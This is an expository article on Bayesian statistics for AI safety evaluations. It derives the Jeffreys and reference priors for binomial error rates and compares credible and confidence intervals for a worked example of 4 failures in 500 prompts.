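# Jeffreys and Reference Priors for Judging Reported Error Rates in AI Safety Evaluations

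## What a reported error rate estimates and how it can be wrong

An AI safety evaluation gives a model a set of test items and counts the responses that break a stated rule. For a language model, the items are usually written prompts, and a failure might be an answer that helps with a crime. The reported error rate is the share of items on which the model fails. Developers and regulators read it as a forecast of how often the model will fail on similar requests, and the forecast can be wrong. Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to compute how wrong it is likely to be. This requires a prior, which is a starting assumption about the error rate. The Jeffreys prior and the reference prior are two default choices, and conclusions drawn from them do not depend on whether the analyst writes the error rate as a percentage, as odds or on some other scale.

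Published results seldom include such a computation. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures, typically with no confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, argues that researchers have wrongly treated evaluations as deterministic measurements when they are experiments with noisy results.

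Suppose a model fails on 4 of the 500 prompts in a test suite, giving a reported error rate of 0.8%. The developer will release the model only if its true error rate is at most 2%.

### From a count to a probability

A Bernoulli trial is a single test with two possible outcomes, such as a response that fails with probability 0.8% and passes otherwise. Evaluators commonly treat each response this way. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), for example, scores a response as 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is safe and coherent. The probability that the model fails on an item drawn from a stated population is p. This is the estimand, the quantity the evaluation sets out to estimate, and the population is part of its definition. The stress-testing experiments ran the same prompt many times at fixed settings, so their failure probability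 describes repeated answers to one prompt. For the 500-prompt suite, p describes new prompts of the same sort.

If the trials are independent and all have the same p (statisticians write "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed), the number of failures k in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

P(k | p) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items fail. When k is fixed at the observed 4 and p varies, the expression is the binomial likelihood. It equals 0.196 at p = 0.8% and 0.018 at p = 2%, so four failures are nearly eleven times as probable at the lower rate.

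The likelihood is the probability of the data for an assumed p. A release decision requires the probability of p given the data, which Bayes' theorem supplies. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values of p before the test, then multiplies it by the likelihood and rescales the product to add up to 1, giving the posterior distribution. If p could only be 0.8% or 2%, and both were equally probable before the test, the posterior probability of the 2% rate after 4 failures in 500 would be 8.5%. A sceptic who initially gave the 2% rate a probability of 90% would end at 46%. In practice, p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior is a curve. A flat curve is not a neutral choice, because a prior that is flat in p is uneven in the odds or the logarithm of p.

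The relevant number for the release decision is the exceedance probability, P(p > 0.02 | 4 failures in 500), which is the posterior probability that the true error rate is above the limit. The developer can compare it with the risk it is willing to accept, say 5%. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) illustrate why a point estimate is not enough in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. In their example, a model's capabilities become a concern above a threshold of 25% correct answers. Scores of 24.9% and 25.1% are practically the same evidence, but a rule that uses only the score would classify the first as harmless and the second as risky.

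Uncertainty about p can also be expressed as a range. A 95% credible interval contains p with 95% posterior probability. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals should contain the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations, but this does not give the probability that any particular interval contains it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical rule that accepts a customer-support model only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures per billing conversation is below 2.5%.

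An interval method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated evaluations, and it can be lower than the stated level. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions per evaluation, the most common type of 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 1, but safety error rates tend to be near 0, where this type of interval is least reliable.

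### What the standard error leaves out

That common interval uses the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over repeated evaluations. The usual formula for a proportion is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. For 4 failures in 500 trials, it gives 0.40 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score, which is a clear improvement on reporting the score alone.

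The standard error does not give the probability that the true error rate p exceeds the 2% limit, though. The limit is three standard errors of 0.40 points above the estimate, and a reader who applies the normal curve would put the chance of a gap that large at about 0.13%. But 0.40 points is the standard error for a model whose error rate is 0.8%. For a model exactly at the limit, the standard error is 0.63 points, so the same gap is only 1.9 standard errors, and the exact binomial probability of four or fewer failures is 2.8%. Both percentages are probabilities of a result for an assumed p, calculated without a prior, so neither is the probability that p exceeds 2%.

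The formula is even less reliable when failures are rare. With no failures, it gives a standard error of zero whether the suite has 20 items or 20,000, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. Symmetric error bars can also include impossible rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists a harmless-response rate of 99.90% ± 0.15% on one set of child-safety requests, a range that extends to 100.05%. It also lists several rates of 0% or 100% with no error bar.

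### Too few items, the wrong items, the wrong scores

A model with a true error rate of 2% has a 13% chance of getting through 100 independent prompts without a failure. With 500 prompts, the chance is about 1 in 24,000. This is sampling error, which arises by chance from the selection of items and the model's answers to them. The binomial calculation measures it, and adding items reduces it.

Adding more items of the same sort does not fix a suite that misrepresents the requests the model will meet. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 English prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, into 60 languages. The open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of the English originals and with 13.7% of the translated versions. An interval computed from the 200 English results could be sound for English prompts but would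 not measure the error rate for users who write in Swahili. Rewording can have a similar effect. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rephrasings with the same meaning produced new unsafe answers, at rates of 5–13%, that a test of the standard phrasing had missed.

A test set with the right kinds of items in the wrong proportions will also give a misleading error rate. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on another. The error rate in use would be about 13% if nine requests in ten resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, and about 41% if those proportions were reversed. Safety suites are especially prone to this problem because their designers often pick hard or suspicious cases to find faults. The failure rate on such cases may be well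 above the rate in ordinary use, or below it if the model has learned to pass the particular items in the suite. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes generalisation beyond those items a separate requirement, alongside enough data and representative inputs.

Scoring mistakes make the failure count wrong. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in a hundred would report about five failures in 500 responses from a model that never fails. Even when the judge makes no mistakes, what p means depends partly on the scoring rule. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative, so many responses about illegal drugs counted as failures because they gave procedural detail, even though they discouraged use. A laxer rule would have given a lower error rate on the same transcripts.

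The binomial calculation covers only sampling error. A very large suite with unrepresentative items or a faulty judge produces a narrow interval around the wrong error rate. The interval doesn't reveal either problem, so an evaluator has to check the items and the scoring by other means.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Even when the items and scoring are sound, the size of the error bar depends on what the rate is meant to describe. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed items, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. Subtracting either accuracy from 100% gives the corresponding error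 rate.

A formula from Miller shows why the two need different error bars. He treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" and splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

Var(average score) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)] / n

Here x is the model's expected score on an item, so Var(x) measures how much items differ in difficulty. The variance in score across repeated answers to the same item is σ², and E(σ²) is its average over items. Benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of items, so its uncertainty comes only from variation in the answers, E(σ²). The uncertainty in generalised accuracy includes both terms, because a different sample of items could have been easier or harder.

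If the model in the 500-prompt suite always fails on the same 4 prompts and never on the other 496, its benchmark error rate is exactly 0.8%, with a standard error of zero. Its generalised error rate is still uncertain because a fresh draw of 500 prompts could contain one such prompt or nine. With independent draws, the standard error is 0.40 points. If the model instead has a 0.8% chance of failing on every prompt each time it is run, all the variation comes from the answers, and after a single run both error rates have a standard error of 0.40 points. Most real suites will fall between these extremes. Repeated runs reduce only the variance due to the answers. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeats can remove at most two thirds of the variance, and only adding questions reduces the rest.

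NIST tested the distinction on 22 models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the intervals for generalised accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark while the evidence for a difference in generalised accuracy is too weak to count. The usual calculation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy and unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. (Mixed models, a regression technique that NIST also demonstrates, can narrow the generalised interval at the price of further assumptions.)

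Benchmark accuracy suits a developer who wants to know whether a new version does worse than the old one on the same prompts. The 2% release limit concerns future requests, so the quantity to estimate is the generalised error rate.

### Four failures in 500 prompts

An error bar for the generalised rate depends on how the items came into the suite, and the makers of safety suites often produce items in related groups. Neuwinger and colleagues turned each HarmBench prompt into a template with blanks, added two paraphrases of the template, and filled in each of the three in up to five ways. With translation, 200 original prompts became a benchmark of 216,486 prompts. Anthropic tests for help with influence operations using 16 scenarios, each producing 10 conversations. Outside safety, the mathematics test MGSM has the same 250 questions in ten languages. When Miller accounted for the shared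 questions, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

The 500-prompt suite has the same construction, with ten paraphrases of each of 50 templates. The model's four failures could be spread across the templates in several ways, and two examples are enough to show the difficulty.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 500 |
| Templates, with ten paraphrases each | 50 | 50 |
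| Failures | 4 | 4 |
| Reported error rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Release limit | 2% | 2% |
| Templates with at least one failure | 4 | 1 |
| Failures within each of those templates | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The binomial likelihood depends only on the number of prompts and the number of failures, so it is the same in both versions. An analyst who uses the same prior for both will therefore get the same intervals and exceedance probabilities. The evidence still looks different. In version A, leaving out any one template would have changed the count by at most one. In version B, all four failures may come from a single weakness that one template happened to probe ten times. If so, the model would have had no failures without that template and might have had eight with a second one like it. How probable is it, in each version, that the true error rate is above 2%?

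## Deriving the two default priors for an error rate

A flat prior is flat on only one scale, so an analyst who uses one to express ignorance about the model must still choose the scale. When failures are few, that choice can decide whether the model passes a release test. The Jeffreys prior and the reference prior avoid this problem in different ways. Both derivations below assume independent test items, so they do not yet distinguish version A of the 500-prompt suite from version B.

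### One test result and five flat priors

The case for a flat prior rests on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities get equal probabilities unless there is a reason to think one more probable than another. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, use the star Sirius to show that these probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the possibilities are "life around Sirius" and "no life", life has a probability of one half. Splitting "no life" into "planets without life" and "no planets" lowers the probability of life to one third.

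Error rates raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model fails on 1 of 300 independent prompts and the developer's limit is 1%. The analyst could work with the error rate p, its log-odds (log(p/(1 − p))), its logarithm (log p), the average number of prompts per failure (1/p), or the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰). Each of these quantities determines the other four, so an analyst who knows nothing about one also knows nothing about the others.

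To compare the five flat priors, the analyst converts each into a density for p. A prior that is flat in a rescaled quantity φ has a density in p proportional to |dφ/dp|, the rate at which φ changes with p. For φ = log p, this density is proportional to 1/p, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas a prior that is flat in p gives the higher range ten times as much weight as the lower one.

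Most of the results are beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and multiplying it by the binomial likelihood adds the number of failures to a and the number of passes to b. The flat prior on p is Beta(1, 1), so 1 failure and 299 passes give the posterior Beta(2, 300).

| Scale on which the prior is flat | Prior density in p, up to a constant | Posterior after 1 failure in 300 | Posterior mean of p | P(p > 1%) |
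|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | 1 | Beta(2, 300) | 0.66% | 19.6% |
| Chance of a failure in 100 attempts | (1 − p)⁹⁹ | Beta(2, 399) | 0.50% | 9.0% |
| Log-odds | 1/(p(1 − p)) | Beta(1, 299) | 0.33% | 5.0% |
| log p | 1/p | Beta(1, 300) | 0.33% | 4.9% |
| Prompts per failure, 1/p | 1/p² | None | – | – |

The exceedance probability varies by a factor of four, although the data are the same in every row. A developer who accepts a 5% risk of exceeding the limit would release the model if they used a flat prior on log p, but hold it back if they used a flat prior on p.

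The last row has no posterior because its prior, which is flat on 1/p, gives too much weight to tiny error rates for one failure to offset. This prior is improper, meaning the total area under its density is infinite. An improper prior can still lead to a proper posterior, as the flat priors on the log-odds and log p do here. With the flat prior on 1/p, however, the product of prior and likelihood is (1 − p)²⁹⁹/p, and the area under this curve near zero is infinite. A second failure would remove the p from the denominator and make the area finite.

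Software may not reveal the problem. A program that approximates the curve on a grid would report an exceedance probability of about 0.4% if the grid starts at p = 0.01%, and about 0.2% if it starts at 0.0001%. Both figures are products of where the grid starts. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (Demortier, Jain and Prosper, 2010) describes the same error in particle physics, where a common method for setting upper limits has an improper posterior that numerical truncation often hides.

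If the model had passed all 300 prompts, the flat priors on the log-odds and on log p would not have given proper posteriors. This matters in safety testing, where results with no failures are common.

One argument for singling out p is that a flat prior on p makes every number of failures from 0 to 300 equally probable before the test. Kass and Wasserman cite the historian Stephen Stigler, who reads Thomas Bayes as having justified the flat prior this way. An advantage of this argument is that evaluators can observe the counts. But few evaluators would consider 300 failures as likely as none, and the counts can be regrouped just as the possibilities around Sirius can.

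An analyst who picks the flat prior on p and converts it correctly to other scales will get consistent answers. For example, the probability that p exceeds 1% will equal the probability that the odds exceed 1 to 99. But the instruction to "use a flat prior" leaves the scale unspecified, so two analysts can follow it and still disagree.

### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist who also worked on the theory of probability, proposed a rule without this weakness in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946). It uses the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish one value of a parameter from nearby values. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the binomial likelihood:

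log P(k | p) = log C(n, k) + k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is

k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p) = (k − np)/(p(1 − p))

A steep slope means that a small change in p would make the observed count much more or much less probable. The Fisher information I(p) is the average of the squared slope over all the counts that could occur if p were the true rate. The count k has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the average of (k − np)² is np(1 − p), and

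I(p) = np(1 − p)/(p(1 − p))² = n/(p(1 − p))

The Fisher information that n prompts provide about an error rate p is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). With 300 prompts, the information is about 30,300 at an error rate of 1% and 1,200 at 50%. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point is therefore much easier to detect between low error rates than between rates near 50%.

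The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. The number of prompts n affects only the constant, which disappears when the analyst rescales the density to a total of 1:

q(p) = 1/(π√(p(1 − p)))

Here q is the prior density and π is the number 3.14159. The prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), a U-shaped curve that is highest near 0 and 1. It puts 6.4% of its probability on error rates below 1%, compared with 1% for the flat prior on p. After 1 failure in 300, the posterior is Beta(1.5, 299.5), with a mean of 0.50% and an 11.0% probability that the error rate is above 1%. With no failures, the posterior would be Beta(0.5, 300.5), which is still proper. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, contrasts this with the flat prior on the log-odds, which needs at least one failure and one pass to give a proper posterior.

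The proof that the rule works on every scale takes two steps. Let φ be any smooth one-to-one function of p. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to φ is the slope with respect to p multiplied by dp/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives

I(φ) = I(p) (dp/dφ)²

so that √I(φ) = √I(p) |dp/dφ|. The right-hand side is exactly what the change-of-variable formula gives for a density that is proportional to √I(p) on the p scale. An analyst who applies Jeffreys's rule directly to φ therefore gets the same prior as one who applies it to p and then converts the result.

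The rule can be checked by applying it to the log-odds, φ = log(p/(1 − p)). Since dp/dφ = p(1 − p), the information is I(φ) = np(1 − p), and the rule gives a density proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Converting the Beta(1/2, 1/2) density to the log-odds scale, by multiplying it by p(1 − p), gives the same expression. The prior is not flat on either scale, and on the log-odds scale it peaks at an error rate of 50%. The densities on the two scales have different shapes but assign the same probability to every range of error rates.

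Kass and Wasserman point out that other rules for choosing a prior are also invariant, so the Jeffreys prior needs some justification beyond invariance.

### Equal weight for equally distinguishable rates

Jeffreys found his rule through geometry. He started from what statisticians now call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the data, with the average taken under one of them. For two neighbouring error rates p and p + dp, the divergence per prompt is approximately half of (dp)²/(p(1 − p)). It behaves like a squared distance, in which a small step along the p scale has the length

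ds = dp/√(p(1 − p))

Adding up the steps from 0 to p gives a total distance of 2 arcsin √p, so the whole range from 0 to 1 has length π. The Jeffreys prior assigns each interval of error rates a probability equal to its length, measured by this distance, divided by π. The prior is therefore flat in arcsin √p. If we plot each error rate p as the point (√p, √(1 − p)) on a quarter circle of radius 1, the prior spreads probability evenly along the arc.

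On this measure, the distance from 0.1% to 0.2% is about 0.026, and the distance from 50% to 50.1% is about 0.002. Both gaps are a tenth of a percentage point, but the Jeffreys prior gives the lower one 13 times as much probability. The standard error of an estimate on the arc-length scale is about 1/√n, whatever the true rate. A test therefore needs about 1,450 prompts to bring the standard error down to the size of the gap between 0.1% and 0.2%, and 250,000 to bring it down to the size of the gap between 50% and 50.1%.

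Kass and Wasserman describe this as a better-founded version of the intuition behind flat priors. The prior is still uniform, but over distances that do not depend on how the analyst labels the error rates. They also note that a different measure of discrepancy can give a different distance, and so a different prior.

A theorem by Nikolai Chentsov narrows that choice. It concerns sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything in the data that bears on the unknown parameter. For 300 independent prompts with the same failure probability p, the number of failures is sufficient, because the order of passes and failures adds no information about p. Replacing the full list of results with the count should therefore not change the distance between two error rates. Chentsov considered rules that define distances for statistical models in general by adding up small steps, as the formula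 for ds does. He proved that, apart from a constant factor, the Fisher distance is the only one that stays the same whenever a sufficient statistic replaces the data.

The constant factor doesn't affect the prior because the total probability must be 1. Anyone who accepts Chentsov's condition and assigns equal probability to equal distances therefore gets Beta(1/2, 1/2). The theorem justifies the distance but not the equal probabilities. The endpoints of two intervals can be equally easy to tell apart even though one interval is more likely to contain the true error rate, as when a model's failures are almost certainly rare.

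### The reference prior

The Spanish statistician José Bernardo reached the same prior from a different starting point in 1979. He looked for the prior that leaves the most for the data to teach. (Kass and Wasserman use "reference prior" for any prior chosen by a formal rule and call Bernardo's version the Berger–Bernardo prior. Here the term has Bernardo's narrower meaning.)

Let x be the result of a test and q(p | x) the posterior. The divergence between posterior and prior measures how much the analyst has learned from that result. Before the test the result is unknown, so the expected information is the average over possible results:

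J(q) = E[log(q(p | x)/q(p))]

The expectation averages over both p, drawn from the prior, and x, drawn from the binomial distribution for that p. A prior concentrated around 1% leaves little to learn about p, so its expected information is small.

Maximising J for a single test, however large, produces a strange prior that is confined to a finite set of error rates. If the test is one prompt, the prior puts half its probability on a model that always fails and half on a model that never fails, because a single result then shows which model it is. Bernardo instead imagined repeating the whole test k times and letting k grow without limit, until the results would determine p exactly. The expected information in this limit is the missing information, and the reference prior maximises it. In *Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011), he stresses that the repetition is infinite because only an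 unlimited series of tests would supply all the missing information, not because it is mathematically convenient.

The limit creates a technical problem, because an exact real number contains infinitely many digits and the missing information is infinite for any continuous prior. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, solve it by comparing priors before taking the limit. Write Jₖ for the expected information from k repetitions. A prior q maximises the missing information if, for every other candidate r,

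lim (k → ∞) [Jₖ(q) − Jₖ(r)] ≥ 0

when the analyst restricts both priors to the same closed, bounded range and rescales them to a total of 1. The inequality has to hold for every such range. The definition also requires q to be "permissible", which means that it always yields a proper posterior and that this posterior is close, on average over possible data, to what a proper prior on a large bounded range would give. Beta(1/2, 1/2) is already proper, so it meets this requirement automatically.

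Berger and colleagues also derive an explicit formula, which holds under mild conditions:

q(p) = lim (k → ∞) fₖ(p)/fₖ(p₀), where fₖ(p) = exp{E[log q*(p | x₁, …, xₖ)]}

The expectation is over the results of k repeated tests when the true rate is p. The starting prior q* is almost arbitrary, and p₀ is any fixed error rate between 0 and 1. To evaluate fₖ at a given p, the analyst works out the posterior for each possible set of results and averages the logarithm of its height at p. Error rates that the tests would estimate more precisely have taller, narrower posteriors, so they receive more prior weight. When the algebra is too hard, a computer can estimate the average by simulation.

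For a binomial error rate the algebra is short. After N = kn prompts, the posterior is close to a normal curve centred on the observed rate, with standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/N). Its log height at the true p is −log(s√(2π)) minus half the squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations. That squared distance averages 1, so

fₖ(p) ≈ e^(−1/2)/(s√(2π)), which is proportional to √N/√(p(1 − p))

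The factor √N cancels in the ratio fₖ(p)/fₖ(p₀), leaving 1/√(p(1 − p)) up to a constant. This is the Jeffreys prior.

The same reasoning applies to any model with one continuous parameter whose posterior becomes normal as data accumulate, with a spread set by the Fisher information. Berger and colleagues credit the general proof to Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron. The large-sample formula behind it, which Kass and Wasserman reproduce, also shows how much is at stake. With i(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) for the information from one prompt, the expected information from N prompts is approximately

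½ log(N/(2πe)) + ∫ q(p) log(√i(p)/q(p)) dp

Only the integral depends on the prior, and it is largest when q is proportional to √i(p). For Beta(1/2, 1/2) the integral is log π, or 1.14, and for the flat prior on p it is exactly 1. The difference is about a fifth of a bit. The reference prior is therefore only slightly better than the flat prior by the criterion that defines it, even though the two give exceedance probabilities of 11.0% and 19.6% in the example.

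The result also depends on how one measures information. In his 2011 discussion, Bernardo considers a family of alternative measures that the statistician M. Ghosh examined. Most also give Beta(1/2, 1/2), but the chi-squared distance gives Beta(1/4, 1/4), which would lower the exceedance probability in the example to 7.7%. Bernardo sees no reason to prefer the chi-squared distance and argues that the standard measure has better properties, including additivity, which means that the information from independent tests adds up.

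Like Jeffreys's rule, the reference rule gives consistent results on every scale, as Berger and colleagues prove. Changing from p to φ multiplies the prior and posterior densities by the same factor, |dp/dφ|, which cancels in their ratio in the definition of J. Every candidate prior therefore has the same expected information on both scales, so the prior the rule selects on one scale is the converted form of the prior it selects on the other. The two rules can give different priors for models that lack the usual large-sample behaviour and for questions involving several unknown rates.

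### Ignorance or convention

Beta(1/2, 1/2) is an assumption about the error rate rather than a neutral description of ignorance, even though two derivations lead to it. It gives a 50% probability that the model fails on more than half of all prompts, which hardly anyone believes about a model nearly ready for release. Other formal rules give different priors. According to Kass and Wasserman, a rule by Arnold Zellner gives a prior between the Jeffreys prior and the flat prior on p, and one by Melvin Novick and W. J. Hall gives the flat prior on the log-odds.

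Jeffreys moved away from the idea that each state of knowledge has one correct prior. Kass and Wasserman trace how he came to compare priors to units of measurement, which scientists can settle by international agreement. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) similarly argue in *Rejoinder* that a single default could become universal only if the statistical community formally decided to use it. When Irony and Singpurwalla (1997) asked Bernardo whether people who use such priors are honest Bayesians, he said they are not dishonest but often do not fully understand what the priors imply.

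Reference analysis can include agreed knowledge. If everyone accepts that the error rate is below 10%, the reference prior is the same curve cut off at 10% and rescaled. With 1 failure in 300, the cutoff makes no practical difference because the data already make rates above 10% extremely improbable. A belief that the rate is probably below 0.1% would change the result, and the analyst would have to state and defend it as a separate prior.

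### How the stopping rule changes the prior

The evaluator's stopping rule is a more serious test of neutrality. Suppose one evaluator decides in advance to run 300 prompts and sees a single failure, on the last one. Another keeps testing until the first failure, which comes at prompt 300. Both have the same transcripts in the same order.

For the evaluator who stops at the first failure, the random quantity is the number of prompts m, with probability p(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹. At m = 300 this is p(1 − p)²⁹⁹, which differs from the binomial likelihood only by the constant factor 300. But the Fisher information is an average over results that could have occurred, and these differ. For tests of this kind it equals the expected number of prompts divided by p(1 − p). With a fixed suite the expected number is n. With testing until the first failure it is 1/p, so

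I(p) = 1/(p²(1 − p))

and the Jeffreys prior becomes p^(−1)(1 − p)^(−1/2). Low error rates lead to long tests, which can distinguish low rates more finely, so the rule gives them extra weight. The prior is now improper, but the posterior after one failure is always proper. The reference rule gives the same prior.

| | 300 prompts fixed in advance | Testing until the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, up to a constant | p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ | p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ |
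| Jeffreys prior, up to a constant | p^(−1/2)(1 − p)^(−1/2) | p^(−1)(1 − p)^(−1/2) |
| Posterior | Beta(1.5, 299.5) | Beta(1, 299.5) |
| Posterior mean of p | 0.50% | 0.33% |
| P(p > 1%) | 11.0% | 4.9% |

With a 1% limit and a 5% tolerance, the model fails the release test under the fixed design and passes under the other. A cap on the number of prompts can also change the result, even if the evaluator never reaches it. If the evaluator had planned to stop at the first failure or after 1,000 prompts, whichever came first, the exceedance probability would be 5.8% and the model would fail.

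Critics of the Jeffreys prior say this violates the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence a test provides about p is in the likelihood function for the observed data. Likelihoods that differ only by a constant factor should then lead to the same conclusion. Robert and colleagues call the construction of Jeffreys priors the most standard example of a prior that conflicts with the principle. The objection is intuitive in safety testing because the evaluator's plans don't affect how the model answers a prompt. An analyst who uses any single fixed prior avoids the problem, because proportional likelihoods then give identical posteriors.

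Objective Bayesians accept that the prior depends on the experiment's design but deny that this violates the likelihood principle. In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo argues that the principle applies once the data are in, while the analyst derives a reference prior beforehand, from the design. He agrees that a person's real beliefs about p should not depend on the design. But a reference prior represents the case in which prior information is minimal relative to what a particular experiment could reveal, which varies with the design, rather than anyone's beliefs. He recommends reporting the reference posterior, for several designs if necessary, next to the analyst's own posterior as a standard of comparison.

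Demortier and colleagues give the same defence. In large samples the likelihood dominates and the choice of prior rarely matters, but they would treat results from small samples as preliminary until the analyst has checked how much the results change with the prior. Kass and Wasserman call it dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknown parameters.

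The reply is consistent, but it does not settle whether a developer should act on 11.0% or 4.9%. If a reference posterior describes what one could conclude from minimal prior information under a given design, it is a benchmark, and the developer must still judge which prior is reasonable for this model. An organisation could instead adopt Beta(1/2, 1/2) for every test, whatever the stopping rule. It would then satisfy the likelihood principle and keep its conclusions consistent across scales. However, neither rule prescribes this prior for tests that end on a failure, so only convention would justify using it there.

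An evaluator who follows the design-based rule has to record how testing ended, because a report of "1 failure in 300 prompts" is not enough to determine the prior. Leaving this out matters most when there are few failures. If a model fails 10 times in 3,000 prompts, the probability that its error rate is above 0.5% is 9.1% if the evaluator fixed the number of prompts in advance and 6.9% if testing stopped at the tenth failure.

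## Computing the interval and the chance that a limit is exceeded

With the Jeffreys prior, an analyst can compute the uncertainty in an error rate using only the number of prompts the evaluator ran and the number the model failed. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and that the evaluator fixed their number in advance.

### Adding one half to each count

1. Run each of the n prompts once and count the failures, k, and the passes, n − k.
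2. Add one half to each count. The posterior is Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2).
3. Find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the posterior, which are the values of p with 2.5% and 97.5% of the probability below them. They are the ends of the equal-tailed 95% credible interval. If the model never failed, set the lower end to 0.
4. Find the exceedance probability, P(p > limit).

Beta quantiles have no simple formula, but spreadsheets and statistical software compute them. In Python:

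```
from scipy.stats import beta

k, n, limit = 4, 500, 0.02
posterior = beta(k + 0.5, n - k + 0.5)

low, high = posterior.ppf([0.025, 0.975])  # 95% interval
upper = posterior.ppf(0.95)                # one-sided 95% upper bound
risk = posterior.sf(limit)                 # P(p > limit)
```

For 4 failures in 500 prompts, the posterior is Beta(4.5, 496.5). Its mean is 0.90%, slightly above the reported 0.8%, because the prior has the same effect as adding one prompt counted as half a failure. The 95% interval runs from 0.27% to 1.89%, and there is a 1.7% probability that the true error rate is above 2%. A developer who accepts a 5% risk of exceeding the limit would release the model. The result is the same for versions A and B of the suite, so the developer should trust it only if the prompts are independent.

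Requiring the 95% interval to lie below the limit is stricter than applying a 5% tolerance, because only 2.5% of the probability lies above the interval. The one-sided 95% upper bound matches a 5% tolerance, because 5% of the probability lies above it. Here that bound is 1.68%.

### Six intervals for the same result

Evaluators have several other ways to put an interval around 4 failures in 500. The normal interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a bootstrap interval, a computer draws 500 results at random from the 500 observed ones, allowing repeats, and records the failure rate. It does this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the rates.

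The Wilson interval contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated as if p were the true rate. Whether it includes the 2% limit therefore depends on the standard error at 2%, which is not the case for the normal interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a value of p only if the probability of a count at or below the observed one, or the probability of a count at or above it, would be less than 2.5% at that p. Statisticians call it exact because its coverage never falls below the stated level.

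The table compares these four with the credible intervals from the flat prior on p and the Jeffreys prior. The last two columns give each method's coverage for 500 independent prompts at two possible true error rates. Coverage is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains the true rate.

| Method | 95% interval for 4 failures in 500 | Width, in points | Coverage if p = 0.7% | Coverage if p = 1.5% |
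|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.20% to 1.60% | 1.40 | 85.5% | 93.2% |
| Normal | 0.02% to 1.58% | 1.56 | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| Jeffreys | 0.27% to 1.89% | 1.62 | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Flat prior on p | 0.32% to 2.03% | 1.71 | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Wilson | 0.31% to 2.04% | 1.73 | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.22% to 2.04% | 1.82 | 99.0% | 96.0% |

The normal and bootstrap intervals are the narrowest because their upper limits are too low. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) shows the same pattern in general, with the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals shorter on average than the normal interval except when p is near 0 or 1. Most safety error rates are near 0 or 1, so a better interval for them will be wider.

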